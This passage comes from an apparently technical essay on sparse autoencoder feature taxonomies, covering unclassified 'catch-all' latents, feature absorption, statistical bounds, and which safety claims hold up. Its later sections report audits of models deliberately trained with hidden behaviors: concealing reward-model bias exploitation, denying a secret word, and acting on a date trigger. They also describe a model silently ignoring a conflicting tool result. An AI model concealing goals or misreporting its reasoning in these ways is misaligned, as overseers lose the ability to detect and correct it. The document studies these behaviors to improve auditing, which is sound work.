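Besides measuring variance, researchers can measure the gap by tracing how information flows through a model. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 for an 18-layer model, using a relative of the SAE that imitates what the layers compute. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 39 percent of the influence, weighted by path strength, passed through the error at some point. An explanation made only of latents can therefore leave out much of the computation, though this percentage can't be compared with the ones in the table.

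### Features with no latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested how completely Anthropic's largest dictionaries covered the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly at the end of the phrase. A language model described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept specifically. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" was not specific enough, but "especially Richard Feynman" just qualified.

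The model could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in a dictionary of 34 million latents.

They then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more often a concept's name appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have a latent. In each of three dictionaries, the chance passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was roughly one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary, which had about 1 million live latents, and about 12 times lower for the largest, which had about 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

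This resembles literary warrant in libraries, where a topic gets its own Dewey number only after enough people have written about it. But a feature without a latent may have no entry of its own to classify, whereas a book on an obscure topic still goes in a broader class and a case of bubonic plague filed under "other" still has a record.

A missing latent doesn't prove that the SAE has lost the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, lists reasons a search for a latent can fail, including the choice of layer, the sparsity setting and too few examples in the training data.

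A chess-playing model allows a cleaner test because the true position of every piece is known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2024 experiment in which the best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 on whether single latents tracked properties of the board. *Linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on labeled examples to read a property from activations, scored 0.98. The model clearly represented the properties, but the SAE dictionaries often lacked single latents that tracked them well. Some strategic concepts were also hard to read with probes, so a latent is sometimes missing because the model itself represents the concept poorly.

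Rarity causes the same problem in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for latents that match labeled features of birds and found none dedicated to purple underparts, which very few of the photographs show. It also scored an untrained SAE as a control. The matching scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because more latents mean more chances of an accidental match. A larger dictionary can therefore seem to cover more concepts without having learned any.

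Since nobody has a full list of the features in a real model, some researchers build artificial activations from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them for each sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8).

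When a few features were common and most were rare, as in real text, four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent (fewer than 300). Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200 features but still explained 67 percent of the variance.

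Such results depend heavily on the setup. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. No single recovery rate from artificial data will carry over to a language model, but the warning that good reconstruction can coexist with poor recovery still applies.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger artificial benchmark with 16,384 features. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Even if every latent perfectly captured a different feature, 12,288 features would have no latent. A taxonomist who then labeled every latent correctly would have an empty catch-all class but would have classified only a quarter of the features.

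In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built such an ideal dictionary to check the scores researchers use to compare SAEs. One score, which measures how well removing latents eliminates an unwanted association, ranked the ideal dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has the right features.

### Gaps inside named classes

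The features that do have latents can still go unrecorded. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever "short" is present, "starts with S" is present too. An SAE could represent the word with one latent for each property. If s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for "short", that solution is

x ≈ 1 × s + 1 × w

Training rewards the SAE for using few latents, however, and a cheaper solution is available. The second latent can store the combined direction s + w, so that it reproduces the word alone:

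x ≈ 1 × (s + w)

The general latent now has to stay off for "short", since otherwise the sum would contain s twice. It still fires for "snake" and "seven", so it looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it misses "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

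In one example, from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of that direction.

To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter from a latent whose obvious label is "short".

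A taxonomist would put both latents in named classes, with labels that look right. Automated descriptions are unlikely to reveal the missed cases, because they are based on examples where a latent fires, not examples where it should have fired but didn't. Similarly, a count of cases in ICD-10's chapter on respiratory diseases misses COVID-19 pneumonia, which is coded elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues also measured how often absorption happens. They trained a linear probe for each first letter and examined the words the probe classified correctly. They counted a word as absorbed if none of the main latents for its letter fired and a single other latent clearly supplied the letter instead. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed. They regard it as an underestimate because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the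 main latent fires only weakly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers released. The rates were higher in SAEs with more latents or with fewer latents active at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same pattern across all 26 letters.

Absorption also depends on the SAE's design. *Matryoshka* SAEs train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, so a general latent in an early part can't rely on later, more specific ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, this cut first-letter absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. In a comparison of seven designs, enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved the automated descriptions for all of them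 but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka. With the other designs, a larger dictionary could therefore shrink the catch-all class while the named classes miss more of the cases they should cover.

Sparsity can also hide specific features behind a general one. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a "fruit" direction that stands in for separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present, each active latent costs λ, and each fruit differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate latents cost kλ. One shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

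α² × k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. If the fruits are more alike, with α = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.06. So under a given penalty, an SAE is most likely to lose the distinctions between similar things. Real SAEs may not follow this formula exactly, because it assumes a simple artificial hierarchy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built hierarchies into their benchmark too, arranging 10,880 of the features in trees where a specific feature can be present only if its parent is. They scored how well each latent's firing matched the feature it most resembled, using F1, which combines how often the feature is present when the latent fires with how often the latent fires when the feature is present. The best SAEs reached about 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.974 for linear probes on the 4,096 most common features. When more latents could fire at once, they missed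 fewer cases but fired more often when the feature was absent.

Every feature in this benchmark is a linear direction by construction, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs and how researchers train them, including the decision to use fewer latents than features. Real models may add further difficulties.

### Why 30 percent is a lower bound

Suppose researchers report that latents in the catch-all class account for 30 percent of the variance in an SAE's output, a figure they would first have to convert from the class's share of latents. Suppose also that the SAE reproduces 80 percent of the variance in the activations, which is close to the fit of an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B. Finally, suppose that a tenth of the named latents' contribution comes from absorbed features that their labels don't mention, and that the shares can be added together.

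| Part of the activations | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 100% − 80% | 20.0% |
| Catch-all class | 30% of 80% | 24.0% |
| Absorbed features in named classes | 10% of the remaining 56% | 5.6% |
| Correctly classified | What is left | 50.4% |

The unclassified share is 49.6 percent, not 30. Features that the SAE never learned have no row of their own, because whatever it fails to reproduce of them is already in the reconstruction error. If r is the share that the SAE reproduces, c the reported catch-all share and a the absorbed share of the named classes, the total is

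unclassified = 1 − r × (1 − c) × (1 − a)

The unclassified share equals c, the catch-all class's share, only if the SAE reproduces everything and no named latent hides an absorbed feature. Any reconstruction error or absorption makes it larger. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 67 percent of the variance outside the main direction. Even with no absorption, a catch-all class of 30 percent would leave 1 − 0.67 × 0.70, or 53 percent, of that variance unclassified.

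## How can a catch-all class be examined and reported?

Researchers can inspect the latents in a catch-all class, unlike features that the SAE never learned. What they learn depends on how many latents they inspect and how they choose them. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, a common size, and 4,915 of them (30 percent) are unclassified. Researchers want to know how many latents respond to personal details such as phone numbers, and they find that 0.5 percent of the classified ones do.

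### Bounds without inspection

A report can bound the share of all latents that have a property, even if some latents are unclassified. If r is the unclassified share and p is the share of classified latents with the property, the overall share lies between p × (1 − r), if no unclassified latent has it, and p × (1 − r) + r, if all of them do. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives these worst-case bounds for any kind of missing outcome. Narrowing them requires a further assumption.

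| Unclassified share (p = 0.5%) | Lowest overall share | Highest, with no assumption | Highest, if the property is at most ten times as common in the catch-all class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375% | 25.375% | 1.625% |
| 30% | 0.35% | 30.35% | 1.85% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 50.25% | 2.75% |

Ranges this wide are almost useless for a rare property, but they can be informative for a common one. If 80 percent of the classified latents respond to single words and 25 percent of all latents are unclassified, the overall share that respond to single words is between 60 and 85 percent, which is a majority even at the low end.

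Assuming the unclassified latents are missing at random would give a single figure, 0.5 percent. Spreading them proportionally over the named classes, as the Global Burden of Disease study does with many garbage-coded deaths, would give the same figure. Manski points out that no data can refute the missing-at-random assumption, because the data contain nothing about the missing outcomes. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

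The last column of the table is a compromise, but anyone who uses it has to justify the factor of ten. In the invented hepatitis example, chronic infection was 20 times as common in the catch-all class as among the classified patients, so a limit of ten would have been wrong.

Recording why each item is unclassified, instead of using one undivided "other" class, can also narrow the range. In *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, Jiang and Ding (2018) use the types of missing answers in a survey of HIV in Malawi to get narrower bounds. Suppose that 20 of the 30 unclassified percentage points are latents that nobody examined because the money ran out partway through a shuffled list, and the other 10 are latents that people examined but could not explain. Because the list was shuffled, the skipped latents should resemble the 80 percent that people examined, so only the unexplained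 ones need worst-case treatment. The range shrinks from 0.35–30.35 percent to about 0.44–12.9 percent.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose the researchers inspect a random sample of 300 of the 4,915 unclassified latents and find none that responds to personal details. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula known as the *rule of three* to surgeons who report no complications. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, where n is the number of cases. This follows because, if the true rate is q, the chance of n cases in a row without an event is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n × q is about 3.

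With a sample of 300 latents, the upper limit is 1 percent, or 49 of the 4,915 unclassified latents. About 57 of the classified latents have the property, so the whole dictionary has between about 57 and 106, or 0.35 to 0.65 percent. Without the sample, the upper limit for the dictionary would be 30.35 percent.

This takes little time. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for diagnosing why latents lack good descriptions. Three experts who tried it usually needed about a minute per latent, so 300 latents would take about five hours.

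The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every case they see. If they recognize only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). If s is 60 percent, the limit rises to 1.67 percent, or 82 latents.

A detection rate of sixty percent may not be pessimistic. Kim and colleagues compared experts' results with a reference set that one of the researchers had labeled with help from a language model. The experts labeled a few latents by hand, and a classifier extrapolated most of the results from those labels. Each expert's results included 67 to 87 percent of the latents labeled patternless in the reference set, but only 23 to 44 percent of those that split one concept arbitrarily between them. The reference labels are also judgments, so these percentages measure agreement and are only a rough guide to detection. A project can measure its own detection rate by mixing known cases into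 the sample, much as Jedryszek and Crook used control latents to test their judge.

Veterinarians face the same problem when they certify that a herd is free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. The formula in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* combines the chance that an infected animal is in the sample with the chance that the test detects it. It also takes into account that the population is finite, which the rule of three ignores. For larger samples of the 4,915 latents with no case found, it gives these 95 percent limits:

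| Latents inspected | Most cases that could exist, perfect detection | Most cases that could exist, 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 22 |
| 2,458 (half) | 4 | 8 |
| 4,670 | 0 | 3 |
| 4,915 (all) | 0 | 3 |

If only one latent in the class has the property, the chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of the class inspected. Ruling out even a single case with 95 percent confidence therefore requires inspecting 95 percent of the class, or about 4,670 latents. At a minute each, that takes 78 hours, which is feasible for this dictionary but not for one with 34 million latents.

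If an inspector recognizes 60 percent of the cases they see, inspecting the whole class has only a 60 percent chance of finding a case that occurs once. Four independent inspections would raise this to 97 percent. But inspectors who see the same examples will probably make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

Inspectors also raise false alarms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows for false positives by setting a cutoff in advance. If the number of animals that test positive does not exceed the cutoff, the veterinarian can still be 95 percent confident that the infection is rarer than a stated level. For latents, it is usually simpler to reexamine each flagged latent with more text.

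### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

The rule of three works only for a property that someone has thought to look for. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, gives the approximate chance that the next item will be of a new kind, including one nobody thought to look for. It is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size.

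Suppose 200 of the 300 inspected latents show no pattern, and the other 100 fall into 40 kinds that the taxonomy lacks. Eight kinds appear often, 8 appear twice and 24 appear once. Dividing the 24 kinds that appear once by the 300 inspected latents gives an estimate that about 8 percent of further latents should belong to a kind that nobody has seen yet. Among latents with a recognizable pattern, the estimate is 24/100, or 24 percent.

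A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. It adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice, to the number already seen:

40 + 24² / (2 × 8) = 76

So about 36 kinds remain unseen, nearly as many as the inspectors have found. Few of those 36 are likely to be common, because common kinds tend to appear early.

Small samples make the estimate uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any population. At 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 30 percentage points for 300 draws and 7 points for 5,000. The error is usually much smaller, but an estimate of 8 percent from one afternoon's work is weak evidence.

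The definition of a "kind" matters even more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to samples from language models and warns that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number of items seen once. This problem is extreme for automated descriptions. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up selected latents on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions, and found 111 different descriptions among the 113 latents that had one. If every wording counted as a kind, the estimated chance of a new kind would be about 97 percent, even though 36 of the latents concerned numbers or quantities. Researchers therefore have to decide how to merge similar descriptions before they count.

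### Ranking by effect

A random sample treats all unclassified latents alike, although some affect the model's output much more than others. To find the influential ones, researchers can switch off each latent in turn, measure how much worse the model's predictions become, and start with the latents that have the largest effect. Delisle and Tan described the 100 latents with the largest effect in each SAE, and also a random 100, which allows conclusions about the rest. If researchers found nothing in a ranked list of 300, they could not apply the rule of three, because the remaining latents had no chance of being selected.

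Averaging a latent's effect over all tokens can hide a large effect if the latent rarely fires. Suppose latent A fires on one token in 10, and removing it raises the model's loss on that token by 0.01. Latent B fires on one token in 10 million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5. Averaged over all tokens, A's effect is 0.001 and B's is 0.0000005, so A ranks far above B even though B's effect is 500 times as large when it fires.

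In practice, B would probably have no measured effect. Delisle and Tan used about 500,000 tokens of text to write descriptions and another 500,000 or so to test them. In a text of that length, B has a 5 percent chance of firing even once.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a shortcut of this kind to look for the latents of a small language model that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The method compares each latent with an artificial decoy that has similar statistics but no link to the answer. It needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and selected 129 of these. The third-ranked latent was active on only 5 percent of the inputs. Enkhbayar did not test the other 32,256 latents and acknowledges that the first cut may have removed rare but important ones.

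Enkhbayar also says that about 75 percent of the 512 "represent noise or spurious correlations". That claim is too strong, because a latent that doesn't help with film reviews may still track something else, such as French verbs. Such a latent belongs under "not relevant to this task".

Ranking latents by their largest single effect, or by their effect per firing, would put B near the top if it fired at all. If a latent doesn't fire in the test text, researchers can search for text that triggers it or activate it artificially, as the *Neuron Persona Library* did with neurons. They also have to check what a latent adds to the output, as with the "John" neuron. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a latent that may fire on words about cats but make the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely".

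### What labeling projects do now

Early projects relied on human raters. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one set of instructions, under which raters were to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters inspected 30 random latents per SAE. They left dead latents out of the total and expected to wrongly label some latents interpretable and others uninterpretable. A sample of 30 also leaves a wide margin of error. If 24 of the 30 are interpretable, the true share could be anywhere from about 61 to 92 percent.

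Automated pipelines often provide no way to record uncertainty. In the scoring method of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which later projects adopted, the judge must answer 1 or 0 for each example and can't answer "unclear". Some prompts for writing descriptions do allow uncertainty. The one in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) asks the describer to note when a feature has no clear single explanation, but it also says that features should have one, which may encourage the describer to find one.

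In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model using SAEs with about a million latents each. GPT-5.5 describes a latent after seeing ten passages in which the latent fires, five of them chosen at random, and the words that the latent promotes and suppresses. It rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and it may answer "Uninterpretable". The prompt includes the sentence "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention." The share of abstentions would directly measure one part of the catch-all class, but the main results don't report it separately. They give the share of an expert's descriptions that fit a theme, such as 86.7 percent for a Java expert.

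They also asked GPT-5.5 to sort the 128 experts in one layer into domains without creating a catch-all group, defined in the prompt as one with members that lack the property in its name. The result has 11 domains and no "other". But the domain "Safety and advice" includes an expert on food recipes and ingredients, and "Culture and recreation" includes one whose label ends in "number theory". Some experts have mixed specialties and fit no single domain well. With no residual group available, GPT-5.5 put them in named domains, much as miscellaneous bones were put in *Megalosaurus*.

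Kim and colleagues come closest to using a separate code for each reason. Their tool gives each latent one of five codes, and they tried it on a dictionary of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Three experts each gave a final code to about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier used these judgments to code the rest.

| Code | Meaning | Latents, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The descriptions fit | 7,319 to 8,403 |
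| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions overlook a shared word part or form | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context | The descriptions overlook a shared topic or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

The two "missed" codes are useful because they mark latents that need only a better description, whereas a noisy latent may require a new SAE. But the counts for the rare codes are unreliable. Averaged over the five codes, the manual labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 against the reference set, and the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

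"Noisy activation" accounts for 43 to 46 percent of the dictionary and serves as its catch-all class. Kim and colleagues say that polysemantic latents, and latents best explained by their effect on the output, may deserve their own codes. The experts could mark a latent "unsure" while they worked, but every latent had to end up with one of the five codes, so the final table does not record their doubts.

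Automated scores alone would have missed most of this class. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with simple score thresholds, the thresholds identified only 10 percent of the noisy latents in the reference set and classed 58 percent as well-explained. Scores can also be misleadingly low. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) displays eight randomly chosen latents that had low description scores but fired reliably on new text written to activate them, and most of them looked interpretable to people.

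### Reporting rules

Four practices from the older schemes would suit feature taxonomies. The most useful is a separate code for each reason. A report on the invented dictionary might divide its 4,915 unclassified latents like this:

| Code | Latents | What would move them out |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern, no class for it (NEC) | 1,200 | A new named class |
| Several unrelated patterns | 615 | More than one code per latent, or a different SAE |
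| Too few firings to judge (NOS) | 500 | More text |
| Examined, no pattern found | 1,900 | A better method |
| Not examined | 700 | An inspection |

A reader can see from this that new classes would remove at most 1,200 latents.

A mark for "examined, nothing found" would serve the same purpose as the Gene Ontology's ND code, which curators attach with a date. At present, a missing description could mean either that a describer tried and failed or that none was ever run. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, 27 of the 140 latents (19 percent) had no description on Neuronpedia.

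Labels also need a date and a version, because they can change while the latent stays the same. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a new way of writing labels for Neuronpedia. The describer now sees which words a latent promotes and which tokens come right after it fires. Under the old method, one latent seemed to respond to a mix of places, political words and code, so a taxonomist might have filed it as polysemantic. The new method labeled it "cities". Another latent's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token after its strongest firing was always an 8.

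A latent's label also depends on which language model writes it. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a page about the new method, lists recent labels with the model that wrote each one, and links to a specific version of the code so that another team can repeat the procedure. For the same latent, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices like these account for most of the variation in description scores. Two catch-all classes defined by scores are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

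The version should also identify the SAE, including its seed. Retraining an SAE is like issuing a phoenix schedule in a library, since latent 1,000 in the new dictionary may be unrelated to latent 1,000 in the old one. Noting which latents reappear under other seeds would help readers decide which labels to rely on. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that tend to reappear were about 4.5 times as likely as the others to have descriptions with a perfect score.

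Finally, a taxonomy needs a rule for when to review its catch-all class. Dewey's editors considered a new number once libraries held more than ten to twenty titles on a topic. For latents, a kind could get its own class if it appears at least three times in a random sample of 300. A kind with 49 members, or 1 percent of the 4,915, would pass in a little over half of such samples, so a project that samples every new edition would usually notice it within a few editions.

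A limit on the total size of the class is easier to state, but a project can evade it more easily too. It can get the class below 25 percent by loosening its criteria, as the two pass marks for the Boltz-1 latents show. Rescoring the same few hundred latents under the old and new criteria would show whether this had happened.

Neither rule would catch a kind with only one or two members. If the taxonomy is meant to warn of something rare, one suspected case has to be enough to start a review, just as Chinese health officials were supposed to investigate every report of pneumonia of unknown cause.

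## Which safety claims survive when a quarter to half of the features are unclassified?

A single suspected case can start a review only if somebody finds it. Some researchers hoped that lists of features would eventually let them go further and prove that a model contains nothing dangerous.

### The hope of a complete list

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., Anthropic, 2022) described how a list of every feature in a model could support claims about its safety. People who test a model's behavior can try only some of the possible prompts. A complete list would cover all prompts, because everything the model does must use features on the list. If no combination of those features could produce a certain behavior, no prompt could produce it either. This idea became known as *enumerative safety*.

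Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that features for deception take no part in certain computations in a model. They didn't expect to find models without such features, since any model that can follow the plot of a spy novel probably needs one. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, which announced the 2023 study of a one-layer model, gave the practical motive. Researchers know all the arithmetic in a network but not why it produces the behavior they see, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

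A proof by enumeration requires the unclassified share, r, to be zero. If the list comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the dictionary must also have a latent for every feature. No taxonomy of a large language model's features has met these conditions, but most safety claims need much less than a complete list.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | r = 25% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature exists and has this effect | An experiment that changes the feature | Holds | Holds |
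| A detector built on named features works | Labeled test cases like those it will meet | Holds for such cases | Holds for such cases |
| This behavior had this cause | An experiment on the cause, or a full account of the influences | Holds for "a cause"; "the main cause" needs over 25% of the influence | Holds for "a cause"; "the main cause" needs an experiment |
| Training changed these units | The model before and after training | Holds, with some changes unexplained | Holds, with perhaps half unexplained |
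| No feature for X exists | A complete list | Fails | Fails |
| Capability X was removed | Many failed attempts to recover it | A taxonomy can't show it | A taxonomy can't show it |
| The model as a whole is understood | Labels for nearly everything, and an account of how the parts interact | Fails | Fails |

For claims about causes, r is a share of the influence on the behavior. For the others, it is a share of the features.

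### Effects and detectors

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They found that features for harm and refusal were together steering the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent.

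This result would hold even if half of the model's features had no label, because the experiment changed one feature and measured what happened. The unclassified features could still affect how the result is interpreted. Some of them may account for the 7 points that were not recovered, and the refusal feature may have other functions that these questions don't involve.

How strongly researchers change a latent also matters. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* reports that biology latents in two small Gemma models could make the models fail some biology questions, but only when the researchers set the latents to negative values, which never occur in normal use. The experiment therefore shows what the latents can do to the model, which may differ from what they usually do.

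Detecting harmful text is a more practical use of named features. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons whose most strongly activating passages, automated descriptions and promoted words all concerned a harmful topic, then flagged text that made those neurons fire. This method needs no labeled examples. It generally found harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

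A test of a detector measures the whole detector, so the unclassified share, r, doesn't enter the calculation. If the detector catches 90 of 100 harmful passages, 90 percent is a fair estimate for similar passages, but it can be wrong for other kinds. If a quarter of later harmful passages activate only unclassified neurons and the detector misses all of those, it will catch 67.5 percent of the total. If half do, it will catch 45 percent. The original test might not reveal this, because people write test passages about harms they can name, and a taxonomy is most likely to have classes for those same harms.

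### Causes

People who investigate an incident want to know why the model acted as it did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The researchers traced the influences on this answer and found that the model had already worked out a number ending in 91 while it read the question. The tool's result also influenced the answer, but less strongly.

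To call the early calculation *a* cause, it is enough to show that it had an effect. To call it the *main* cause, one has to compare it with everything else, including influences that nobody can identify. If the named cause carries a share s of the total influence and unclassified parts carry r, the named cause is certain to be the largest only when

s > r

since the whole remainder might turn out to be one cause. When r is 25 percent, a named cause with 30 percent of the influence passes. But s can't exceed 1 − r, so when r is 50 percent the best possible result is a tie. This is not a remote case, given that 39 percent of the influence in Anthropic's 18-layer model passed through reconstruction error.

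An experiment can settle questions that the accounting leaves open. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Its activations had already represented Russian before it reached that word. The researchers found the same early signs in four more transcripts, where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

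This pattern made them suspect faulty training data. They searched for it and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. This discovery supports their explanation much better than the activations alone could, although retraining the model without those pairs would be a stricter test.

### What training changed

If researchers have versions of a model from before and after some training, they can compare every neuron, labeled or not. They can therefore find changes in the catch-all class as easily as in the named ones. They need labels only to work out what a change means.

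Shone and Dunlap tested this on models with hidden behaviors, using 68 *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that alter an existing model. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, 58 of the adapters had a hidden behavior and 10 did not. Some made a model believe false facts or assume the user's gender. Others made it give hints about a secret word but deny the word when somebody guessed it.

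An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each model without knowing how the model had been trained. It audited each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's output only | 40% |
| Output, plus pushes along the directions that training had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings of individual neurons | 75% |

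The pushes, which require no labels, added 21 points, and the neuron readings then added another 14. One adapter made its model talk about Israeli food only if the date was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

These rates cover only models with hidden behaviors, so they don't include false alarms on models without them. Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the judge, using descriptions of the training as an answer key, which nobody has in a real audit.

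The results suggest that an auditor can manage with an incomplete taxonomy. If training has changed five important neurons and each is unclassified with probability r, the chance that all five lack a label is r⁵, which is 0.1 percent when r is 25 percent and 3 percent when r is 50 percent. The auditor will therefore nearly always have at least one label to work from. This assumes that the labels are independent, which is doubtful if the five neurons do related jobs. However, Shone and Dunlap found that this kind of training mostly reuses functions that neurons already had, so labels from the original model should often still apply.

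### Claims that a feature is absent

The difference between finding something and ruling it out is clearest in audits of a model whose trainers planted a motive in it. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal what it was doing.

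To win, an auditor must discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models. Noticing that the model adds chocolate to recipes isn't enough. In an earlier round, AI auditors could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text that excluded those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a new SAE trained only on generic text. The auditors found latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model. Someone who treated this dictionary as a complete list would have concluded that the model lacked that concept, even though its trainers had taught it.

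A search that finds nothing is still some evidence. Consider a researcher who gives a 10 percent chance that a model has a feature for X and then finds none in the named classes, using a search that would have recognized it. The chance that the feature exists is now

0.1 × u / (0.1 × u + 0.9)

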